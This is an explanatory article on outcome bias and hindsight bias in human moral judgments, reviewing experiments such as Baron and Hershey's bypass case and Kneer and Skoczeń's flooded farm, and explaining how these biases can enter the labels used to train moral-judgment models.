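# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in human labels for moral training data

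## What a moral label is, and two ways an ending can distort it

Developers who want a model to judge conduct usually begin by showing people short descriptions of what someone did and asking how acceptable it was. Each answer is a label, meaning a person's rating or verdict on an example, and developers use labels to train or test the model. The people who supply labels are called annotators or raters.

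Many such descriptions also include the outcome. Psychologists have reported since the 1960s that people tend to rate an action more harshly when they know it ended badly, even if the person who acted could not have foreseen that. An outcome effect is any difference in ratings of the same conduct caused by how it ended, whether or not the difference is a mistake. When the ratings are used as labels, a model trained on them can learn the effect.

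Suppose Maria lends her neighbour a ladder. She has used it for years, and she checks it before handing it over and finds nothing wrong. In one version of the story, the neighbour clears his gutters and returns the ladder that afternoon. In the other, a rung gives way, and he falls and breaks his hip. A crowd worker, paid to do small online tasks, reads one version and then answers a question like the one annotators answered in *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026): "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" The scale runs from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Maria did the same thing with the same information in both versions. If workers who read about the gutters average 4.2 and workers who read about the hip average 3.7, the half-point difference is an outcome effect.

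### From a rating to a trained model

MM-SCALE is a benchmark for models that process images and text together. It contains 21,977 written actions, each paired with an image. Three annotators rate each action, and the mean of their ratings becomes its score. They also mark whether they based their rating on the text, the image or both, and the majority answer becomes the label. Annotators disagree somewhat, with the standard deviation of the ratings for a single item averaging 0.68 points.

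Park and colleagues use their scores to test models. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers training, and formally defines the task as learning a function that takes a scenario and a type of ethics and returns 1 (acceptable) or 0 (not acceptable). The function is ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text, trained on examples from two existing moral datasets, ETHICS and UNIMORAL. The trained model then fills in values missing elsewhere, so its predictions also become labels, which can contain any bias it learned from the original annotators.

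It might seem that averaging would remove the slant. It removes only part of the trouble. Write one annotator's rating of a story with a bad ending as

rating = q + b + e

where q is the average rating people would give without knowing the ending, b is the average shift that the ending causes, and e is this annotator's own deviation. Averaging over K annotators divides the typical size of e by the square root of K. With a spread of 0.68, three annotators leave an error of about 0.39 of a point, and a hundred leave about 0.07. The shift b stays exactly as large as it was. A majority vote has the same weakness if most voters lean the same way, and a model that fits the labels closely will reproduce q + b, because nothing in a label shows where one stops and the other starts.

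*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes an alternative to averaging labels. It treats disagreement as a pattern to learn rather than noise, and adds a layer to the model that learns each annotator's habits. This preserves differences between annotators but would not expose a bias they all share. Many applications also need a single label per text, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

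### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

The shift b can come about in two ways, and writers often run them together.

Outcome bias is an outcome effect on the rating of a decision or agent that the rating's own standard does not allow. The clause about the standard matters. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, point out that a bias is always relative to some standard, so the same habit can be an error under one rule and no error under another. If the question is how sensibly Maria acted on what she knew, the broken hip is beside the point. If the question is whether she owes her neighbour some help with the hospital bill, it may not be. (Philosophers dispute how far results should count in moral assessment generally, under the name of resultant moral luck.)

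Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more likely or foreseeable because one knows that it happened. It distorts a belief about the world, and it can occur even when no one's conduct is being judged. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) note in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* that the term covers several things: misremembering one's own earlier forecast, feeling that the event had to happen, and feeling that one could have seen it coming. The last of these, foreseeability, is the part that bears on both law and moral labels.

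An ex ante judgment of Maria is based on what was known when she handed over the ladder, before the outcome. An ex post judgment is made once the outcome is known. An annotator who has read the whole story can only judge ex post, but may still be trying to answer the ex ante question.

Either bias can occur alone. Suppose the story states that a ladder like this one fails once in ten thousand loans, and that Maria knew the figure. A rater who accepts the figure but still rates her lower because of the fall shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) used this design in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, stating the odds so that the ending could not change them. Another rater might read about the fall and decide that old ladders are obviously dangerous, but still give Maria a 5 because she checked the ladder and meant well. This rater shows hindsight bias without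 outcome bias, because the fall did not change the rating.

Hindsight bias can also produce outcome bias, and negligence is the usual link. Negligence is failing to notice a substantial risk that one should have noticed. Once the fall looks foreseeable, it seems that Maria should have foreseen it, and the rating drops. Baron and Hershey drew the two routes as two arrows, one running straight from the outcome to the evaluation and one passing through judged probability. In the notation used above,

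b = direct shift + w × (change in judged probability)

where w is how much the rating moves for each point of probability. Say that news of the fall costs Maria 0.2 of a scale point directly. Say it also raises the judged chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, and each of those points costs her 0.03. Then b is −0.2 − 0.3, the half point of the example. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell the two parts apart.

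Researchers can distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias by asking separate questions. Strohmaier and colleagues asked how foreseeable a company's bankruptcy had been and how good its director's decisions were. In two studies with 1,729 participants in total, legal professionals who knew that the company had failed tended to rate the bankruptcy as more foreseeable and the decisions as worse.

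But an outcome effect is not always a bias. If the story leaves out whether Maria checked the ladder, a broken rung is some evidence that the wood was rotten and that she had reason to know it. Baron and Hershey accept such inferences as reasonable when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. To show a bias, an experimenter has to tell raters everything relevant that the decision maker knew, and a one-sentence story in a dataset rarely includes all of that.

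### Fischhoff's experiment

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) established hindsight bias with an experiment that did not involve blame. Students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some details favoured the British and others favoured the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the British suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. One group of 20 students read the passage alone. Four more groups of 20 read it with a final sentence giving the result, which was different for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. All the students then divided 100 per cent probability among the four possible results.

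| Result | Mean estimate, no ending given | Mean estimate, told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The estimate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and false endings raised it as much as true ones. The ending also affected how relevant students thought the evidence was. In a Hebrew-speaking group, those who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' late-learned caution at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

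A higher estimate is not in itself a mistake, because, as Fischhoff grants, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about wars of that kind. In the second experiment, students who knew an ending had to answer as they would have if they had not known it, and their estimates still ran 9.2 points above those of students who had not known. In the third, students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of students who did not, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap differed significantly from the original 10.8. Both experiments asked for estimates made without the ending, so learning from the result cannot justify the gap, and it is an error. An annotator who tries to judge Maria on what she knew faces much the same task as these students.

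### How large the effect is

Replications usually report their results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. Maria's two groups averaged 4.2 and 3.7, a difference of 0.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, d is 0.5. If it is 0.68, d is about 0.74, because the groups overlap less. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

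Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the ending gave a higher estimate than about 73% of those who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a d of 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. The open-science group FORRT's replication atlas lists a second failure to replicate Fischhoff (1975), by Pinto in 2024, but its description is so close to that of Seda and colleagues' study that the two may be the same study.

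Findings in the wider literature are also mixed. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. People may still be able to adjust when asked for a hindsight judgment and then a foresight one. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85% under hindsight instructions, then 49.22% when asked for foresight. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting conference posters, from which Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The effect is probably real, but its size on neutral history passages is a poor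 guide to its size in moral ratings, which need their own experiments.

The measured size of an effect also depends on whether each participant sees one version of the case (a between-subjects design) or every version (a within-subjects design). Fischhoff's first experiment was between-subjects. Outcome effects tend to be smaller in within-subjects designs, partly because, as Baron and Hershey note, people may remember the answer they gave to the matching case. Kneer and Skoczeń, who recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, found smaller effects on blame and punishment when people saw both endings. They treat the comparison as a test of the raters' own standard of blame. If raters stop judging the two cases differently once they can see that only luck separates them, that standard probably does not allow for the difference. They also note that a bias could persist even when raters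 see both endings.

Most annotators are in the position of participants in a between-subjects study, because a dataset normally includes each story once, with one ending. Even in MM-SCALE, where annotators rate several actions against the same image, nobody rates the same action under two endings. An annotator who reads that the rung broke never sees the version in which it held, so we should expect the larger, between-subjects effects in labels. A developer cannot measure the shift from the finished dataset, because the version with the other ending was never written.

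## The bypass operation: one decision rated after success and after failure

A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain, which also interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds.

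Baron and Hershey gave this case to students at the University of Pennsylvania and asked them to evaluate the physician's decision. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the students saw the same case, except that the operation failed and the man died. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk of death after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult.

The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite choice would have been inexcusable. A 1 meant it was correct, but the opposite would have been reasonable too. Zero meant the two choices were equally good, −1 meant the decision was incorrect but not unreasonable, and −3 meant it was incorrect and inexcusable. The instructions reminded students to judge the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it".

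On average, participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Their judgment shifted from favorable to roughly neutral, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

In this experiment, the first of five, twenty students each judged 15 medical decisions, with matching cases placed as far apart as possible. In some pairs the patient made the decision himself, in others the problem was in the liver, and in others a physician ordered a diagnostic test. Across the seven matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after success than after failure. One pair showed no effect. Students gave a physician who ordered a worthless test for a foot infection 1.15 if the infection cleared up and 1.20 if it did not. Individual students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in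 the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

### Why Baron and Hershey called it a bias

In the heart case, Baron and Hershey told students everything the physician knew. Students therefore lacked the usual excuse for judging a decision by its result, which is that the result hints at what the decision maker knew. The physician could not have known the result when deciding, so it has no bearing on how good the decision was.

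Baron and Hershey also worded their question carefully. In a 1966 study by Walster, people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse. In 1981, Mitchell and Kalb gave nurses descriptions of a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down, and the nurses' ratings of responsibility depended on whether the patient had fallen out. Baron and Hershey did not regard either result as proof that the raters had made a mistake, because "responsible" can mean "deserving of punishment", and punishing worse results more severely may make sense when nobody can be sure what the person knew. Asking about the quality of thinking rules out that reading.

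The later experiments address most of the objections a sceptic could still raise. One is that students may not have believed the 8% figure was all there was to know, because medicine is never as tidy as the questionnaire made it. For the third experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a young man visiting some holiday cottages can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale that now ran from 30 to −30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. How the gamble would have turned out affected ratings even when he took the certain $200. Students rated that choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won.

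The effect could also come from language, since people do call a choice a "bad decision" when they only mean that it turned out badly, or from reading a death as a sign of poor surgical skill. In the fourth experiment, 29 students were told that the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation and had no say in who did. They also rated the physician's competence from 0 to 100, as if future patients would see the figure. At the end Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes ought to count, and analysed only the ratings of students who answered no. The effect remained but was small, at 2.90 points on the 60-point decision scale and 3.41 on the 100-point competence scale. Some of the students who defended using outcomes gave odd reasons, such as that a good result showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

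The fifth experiment is the most convincing, because in part of it the better decision was paired with the worse result. Baron taught a class on thinking and decision making, and 111 of its members imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a poor idea if it was red, since a red card is evidence that the mystery deck has many of them. So the classmate who lost had chosen better than the one who won. Each student saw only one result, and said before and after seeing it whether they would let the classmate choose for them again. After a win, 13 students became more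 willing and 1 became less willing. After a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The other 29 students given this version did not change.

The reason people do this is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, so that a death makes the 8% risk seem more important. In the second experiment, they asked 41 students to rate the importance of each argument for and against the decision. The outcome shifted those ratings when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose it or when the decision concerned a test. Baron and Hershey could not explain this difference. They also suggested that people learn a generally useful rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and apply it even where it does not hold.

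### The 2023 replication

Twenty students on one campus are too few to estimate the size of an effect reliably. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks where many annotators also work. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They also switched to a between-subjects design, so each person read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

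| Who decided | Study | After success | After failure | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The effect was two to four times as large as in 1988. In the physician's case, the gap between ratings after success and after failure widened, but individual ratings also varied less, which by itself raises d. With the 1988 spread, the new gap of 1.36 would have given a d of about 0.80. In the patient's case, the spread hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase comes from a wider gap.

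Chance may also account for some of the difference between the original results and the replication. The original study had 20 students, so its estimates were very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval for the physician's case ran from 0.06 to 0.99, which just overlaps the replication's interval of 0.94 to 1.26.

The change in design is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference, since nobody in the replication had an earlier answer to repeat. But Aiyer and colleagues also changed other things. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the story, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn participants' attention to the outcome or made them think it was supposed to matter. The participants were also older and more varied than a group of undergraduates, and they judged one case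 instead of 15.

Seeing both endings doesn't guarantee a small effect either. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a d of 1.69 for 46 people who rated decisions with good and bad endings. That d is calculated differently, using the spread of the differences between each person's two scores. Calculated the same way, the d for Baron and Hershey's first experiment is 0.90 over all its cases. The subject matter evidently makes a large difference, and only an experiment that varied the design alone could show how much of the growth in the effect the design caused.

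Most annotators, like the 2023 participants, see only one ending, and a gap of this size could change whether they label a decision correct or incorrect. If the ratings of the physician followed a bell curve, which they can only do roughly on a seven-point scale, about 2% of people would rate the decision below zero after a success and about 39% after a death. If a developer took the majority verdict of three such people, the successful version would almost never be labeled "incorrect", while the fatal one would be about a third of the time.

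Neither study included a group who read the case without an ending, so we can't tell from the results whether the death lowered ratings, the success raised them, or both. In the terms used for Maria's ladder, the experiments measure the difference between the two ratings but not q, the rating people would have given without knowing the outcome. A developer who worries only about stories with bad endings could miss ratings inflated by good ones.

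Aiyer and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the effect. Participants held the decision maker less responsible after failure (an average of 5.51 out of 7) than after success (6.01). This is the opposite of what we would expect if people rated the decision lower because they blamed the decision maker more for a death. Participants also thought it somewhat more likely that most people would choose the operation when they knew it had worked (4.04 out of 5) than when they knew it had failed (3.78). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the effect.

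### Raters who said the outcome should not count

A rater who is swayed by an outcome they consider irrelevant is harder to defend than one who thinks outcomes matter and rates accordingly, because the second rater is at least consistent.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven students' ratings still showed a significant effect of outcome. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet their ratings favoured the successful cases by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points.

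In the replication, 44 people answered 1 or 2 on a five-point scale when asked whether they should take the outcome into account, where 1 meant "definitely not". On average, they rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64). This gap of 0.75 is about two-thirds of the 1.11 found in the whole sample, so believing that the outcome shouldn't count may have reduced the bias a little. The paper's discussion section at one point describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, but its results section shows the opposite.

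This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08 and the ending influenced who was among the 44. They answered the question about principle after reading the ending and rating the decision, and people who had read about a success gave outcomes more importance than people who had read about a failure. The two groups being compared are therefore no longer random samples of the same kind of person. Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment selected students in a similar way, but each student had rated both endings, which makes the comparison safer. Together, the results make it hard to believe that raters can keep outcomes from affecting their ratings just by sincerely believing that outcomes shouldn't matter.

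The other 648 people matter as much. Average agreement that the outcome should count was above 4 out of 5 in every group, whereas almost everyone at Pennsylvania had rejected the idea. The wording may be part of the reason, since the rating question that Aiyer and colleagues print asks people to evaluate the decision and does not mention the quality of thinking. Either way, most of these online workers were not violating their own standard when they rated the physician lower after a bad outcome. Their ratings show an outcome bias only if the question sets a standard that excludes the outcome, and a developer who wants that standard cannot assume that annotators will apply it unprompted.

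### From good decisions to ethical ones

A decision can be foolish without being morally wrong, so a bias in ratings of decision quality need not carry over to moral ratings. But when asked to explain their ratings, some participants in the replication objected on ethical grounds that a physician should not make this choice for a patient. Aiyer and colleagues counted 45 ethical objections among people who read about the physician, 16 after a success and 29 after a failure. The objection is equally valid whether the operation succeeds or fails. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people look for something to condemn after a bad outcome.

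The studies usually cited for an outcome effect on ethics ratings are by Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist formerly at Harvard Business School, and her co-authors. *No harm, no foul* (Gino, Moore and Bazerman, 2008), a working paper revised in 2009, reports six studies of ethically questionable behaviour. Participants judged the same behaviour as less ethical and more blameworthy when it ended badly, even when chance decided the ending and even when they had found the behaviour acceptable before learning how it ended. An analytic mindset could override the effect. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes the abstract of what seems to be an earlier version with two studies, in which participants read short stories with either a good or a bad outcome.

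Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010), in *Nameless + harmless = blameless*, added whether the victim was identifiable as a factor. They reported that actual harm altered judges' verdicts in five laboratory studies. They called this irrational for the same reason Baron and Hershey gave, that actual harm should not alter the verdict if the judge and the decision maker have the same information.

That second paper is now in serious doubt. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated one of its five studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. Max Bazerman co-wrote both the original paper and the replication. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who collected the data for their joint papers, Bazerman states that Gino helped collect the data for all five studies and that he never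 had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

Harvard investigated four of Gino's papers, published between 2012 and 2020, and concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. Neither of the outcome papers was among the four. The reasons to doubt the 2010 paper are the failed replication and Bazerman's loss of confidence. They make it unwise to build on the paper, but it would be unfair to describe its data as fabricated.

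The status of *No harm, no foul* is less clear. Many Co-Authors has no entry showing who handled its data, and another paper's failure to replicate doesn't show that this one would fail. *Outcome Bias in Evaluations of Ethical Decisions* (Aiyer, Chan and Feldman, 2024) reports a replication carried out without any of the original authors, which makes it a better source of evidence than the original six studies. Gino also co-authored a 2016 paper on reducing outcome bias with Sezer, Zhang and Bazerman. Her three co-authors attest on Many Co-Authors that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data, which is reassuring.

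Other groups have also tested whether endings affect moral ratings, and their work suggests that the answer depends on which moral question the rater gets. According to Kupfer's (2026) summary in *Mental states*, Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments found that people judged an act wrong chiefly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and expected it, whether or not harm followed. The outcome affected ratings of blame and punishment far more. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, likewise treated wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment as separate questions.

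However, outcomes also affect wrongness ratings. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) attributes outcome effects on both wrongness and blame mainly to perceived negligence. An annotator asked only whether Maria did anything wrong may therefore still rate her worse because the rung broke. Baron and Hershey blocked the inference from outcome to negligence and still found an effect on ratings of the decision.

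## The flooded farm: how an ending changes ratings of risk, negligence and blame

Baron and Hershey told their students the risk of death, so nobody had to estimate it. Most stories about accidents give no figure, so an annotator judging whether someone was careless has to guess how likely the accident was. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote such a story to study how the ending changes that guess and how the guess changes moral ratings.

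Ms. Russel grows strawberries. During the harvest, her workers live in houses on her land, close to a river that flooded two years ago. In earlier years she took precautions against flooding, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In the neutral version, the river stays low all season and the workers are glad to have the new kitchens. In the bad version, a torrential downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses overnight. Several workers are severely injured, and a worker and his two children die.

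Kneer and Skoczeń recruited 195 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 169 after removing those who rushed, failed a check or were not native English speakers. Each person read one version and answered six questions, the first two on a scale from 0 to 100 and the rest on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | What participants judged | Effect of the ending (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
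| Objective probability | How likely a flood was that year "from an objective point of view" | 0.66 |
| Good reasons for belief | Whether she had good reasons to believe there would be no flood | 0.78 |
| Recklessness | Whether she was aware of a substantial risk of a flood | 0.33 |
| Negligence | Whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk | 0.61 |
| Blame | How blameworthy she was for not installing the protection | 0.70 |
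| Punishment | How much punishment she deserved for it | 1.18 |

All six differences were statistically significant. People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and agreed less strongly that Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect no flood. Kneer and Skoczeń treat the second answer as a measure of subjective probability, meaning how likely a flood should have looked from her position. On the seven-point scales, the bad ending raised average blame by about 1.3 points and average punishment by about 2.

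The ending had a small effect on ratings of recklessness, which is odd because recklessness depends on what Ms. Russel was aware of, and both versions state that she believed there would be no flood. Some readers may have revised their idea of what she knew after learning what happened. Others may have confused recklessness with negligence, which laypeople often struggle to distinguish.

The farm story gave similar results when Kneer and Skoczeń used it again in a later experiment. All six effects were above 0.45, including 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment.

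### From probability to negligence to blame

The ending changed all six ratings, but these results don't show whether a change in one rating affected another. Kneer and Skoczeń examined this with mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating the two parts of the equation for Maria's ladder, which are the direct shift and the shift that passes through an intermediate variable.

The researcher first estimates how much the ending changes the intermediate rating, such as negligence. Then, among people who read the same ending, the researcher estimates how much higher blame ratings are for each extra point of negligence. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the total effect is the direct effect.

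The analysis suggests that the ending affected blame mostly through judgments of probability and negligence. The bad ending raised the subjective probability of a flood. People who thought a flood more likely from Ms. Russel's position also thought her more negligent, and people who thought her more negligent blamed her more. The ending had no significant effect on negligence except through probability. A smaller part of the effect on blame went directly from probability to blame. Once Kneer and Skoczeń had accounted for these routes, the ending's remaining direct effect on blame was not significant, though 169 people are too few to detect a small one.

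For punishment, by contrast, ratings of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the effect. The other two-thirds was direct: even among people who thought the flood equally likely and Ms. Russel equally negligent, those who had read about the deaths wanted her punished more. The probability ratings that mattered were also those of the flood's objective likelihood, not of how likely it seemed to her.

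Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all the experiments with a second story. John is testing a newly repaired car on a normally deserted highway, and he speeds through an intersection. Either no other car is in sight, or he hits one and injures its driver. The ending again affected every rating except recklessness (d = 0.05). The effect was moderate in size for blame (d = 0.52) and larger for punishment (d = 1.45). The effect on blame went through subjective probability and then negligence, as before, but about three-quarters of the effect on punishment was direct.

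### What mediation analysis cannot prove

Kneer and Skoczeń assigned the endings at random, so the ending must have caused the differences between the groups. They did not randomly assign beliefs about probability or negligence, so the later links in the chain are correlations that other causal relationships could also produce.

The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues argue that a bad outcome makes people want to blame someone, and that they then judge that person negligent to justify the blame. Kupfer describes a separate 1992 experiment by Alicke that gives this view some support. It concerned a driver who caused an accident while speeding. The act and the outcome were the same, but people who had reason to think worse of the driver's character also attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness.

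Some raters may also be hard on employers in general. They will give Ms. Russel high scores for both negligence and blame, whichever ending they read. This strengthens the correlation between the two ratings and exaggerates how much of the ending's effect on blame seems to pass through negligence.

The order of the questions may matter too. Participants always rated probability first, then recklessness and negligence, then blame and punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń chose this order because courts roughly follow it, but participants may have kept their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. Annotators usually get only one question about the conduct and may not think about probability at all.

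A better test is to change the intermediate variable directly and see whether the moral rating changes too. Kneer and Skoczeń did this for probability by having an expert witness state the chance of a flood. This removed the outcome's effect on negligence ratings but left a small effect on blame. So the chain probably explains much but not all of the effect on blame.

### Cushman's two processes

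The contrast between blame and punishment fits a theory in Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008). The paper introduces it with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who leave the same bar and both skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree, and in Massachusetts he can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a young girl and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison for vehicular manslaughter. Their behavior seems equally wrong, yet few people would want to give them the same sentence.

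Cushman proposed that two mental processes produce judgments like these. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person who acted believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness rely mostly on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment rely on both.

To test this, Cushman wrote 64 short stories for a website where volunteers answered moral questions. In one set, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. The stories vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether the hand gets burned or the partner happens to let go in time. Each participant read eight stories with different settings and answered the same question about each. Cushman averaged the answers to each story and calculated how much of the variation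 came from each of the three facts.

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the person be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Percentages of variation exaggerate the contrasts because they depend on the squares of the differences between ratings. Their square roots give a fairer comparison. By that measure, whether harm occurred changed wrongness ratings about a fifth as much as whether the person expected harm did, and it changed blame ratings about two-thirds as much.

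In a further experiment, Jenny's partner let go of the metal but then picked up a different hot piece and got burned. People assigned less blame and punishment to someone who had tried to cause harm if the victim was hurt in another way than if the victim was unhurt. Cushman argues that when someone is injured, people look for the cause and clear the would-be attacker of causing the injury, whereas when nobody is hurt, they don't look for a cause and judge the bad intention instead. An ending can therefore lower ratings of blame as well as raise them, even if it has nothing to do with what the person did.

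### When the story leaves out carelessness

Nobes and colleagues think Cushman's stories omit something important, namely whether Jenny took any precautions. A reader who learns that she accidentally burned her partner may reasonably suppose that she should have checked with the teacher or suggested gloves. In that case, the reader blames her for carelessness, and the burn matters only as evidence of it.

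Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, tested this idea with a story that Martin and Cushman had used in 2016. Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile contains either some large sticks or two children, who die instantly. Nobes and Martin also varied what participants learned about how careful she was. In their second study, with 341 people, the story described her as negligent, as not negligent, or as neither.

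Most participants chose a jail sentence for Cynthia only when she had been negligent and the children had died (50 of 60). When the children died but she had not been negligent, 10 of 57 chose jail, and nobody did when she was negligent but hit only sticks. Ratings of blame and wrongness depended far more on negligence than on the ending. The ending had a modest effect on both, mostly because Cynthia seemed more negligent when the children died, according to a mediation analysis.

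When the story left out how careful she had been, participants tended to assume she had been careless. They rated her almost as negligent, and about as blameworthy, as when the story described her as negligent. Annotators may make the same assumption about people in short stories that mention no precautions.

Nobes and colleagues found much the same with a story about a killing. Peter Garmess comes home early while his family is away and hears noises upstairs. He takes a gun or a baseball bat and kills the man he finds in his daughter's bedroom. The man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who has come to collect some of her things. In the first experiment, which had 300 participants, ratings of how much punishment Garmess deserved were 2.00 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when he killed the boyfriend than when he killed the burglar. Perceived negligence accounted for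 1.66 of those points, and for 1.55 of the 1.76 points that the ending added to ratings of wrongness.

Somebody died in both of those versions, which limited the contrast between endings. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar ran off unharmed. The ending now had a direct effect on punishment, which made up a little over half of the total effect. Its effects on blame and wrongness still came mainly through judgments of negligence and, to a lesser extent, of how far Garmess had caused the outcome.

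Some participants in this experiment read that Garmess had no weapon and only called out, and that the startled boyfriend fell down the stairs. For them, the ending made no significant difference to ratings of wrongness, blame or punishment, even when the boyfriend died of the fall. This is better evidence than the mediation analysis because the experimenters set how careless Garmess was. The test is imperfect because a man who only calls out also does less to cause a death.

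A bad ending makes someone seem negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń attribute this to hindsight bias, partly because most people who saw both farmers side by side rated them equally negligent. Nobes and colleagues suggest that readers may instead be updating their views sensibly. Most readers probably assume at first, as Garmess does, that the noise is a burglar. Only those who read the second ending have to consider that it could have been someone harmless, and that Garmess should have checked.

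This explanation works better for Garmess than for Ms. Russel. Every reader of the farm story knows that the river flooded two years ago, so the bad ending does not reveal a danger they had overlooked. Another flood may still be some evidence of how often the river floods, but not of what Ms. Russel had reason to believe beforehand.

### What follows for the wording of labels

Developers can ask annotators whether conduct was wrong, how blameworthy someone was, or what punishment they deserve. In the experiments, the outcome affected answers to these questions by different amounts, as the table below shows. For the last two studies, the table uses partial eta squared, the share of variation that the ending explains after excluding variation due to the other factors the experimenters changed. Because the measures differ, numbers can be compared only within a row.

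| Study | Measure | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman | Share of all variation | 3% | 22% | 20% |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, farm | Cohen's d | not asked | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, driver | Cohen's d | not asked | 0.52 | 1.45 |
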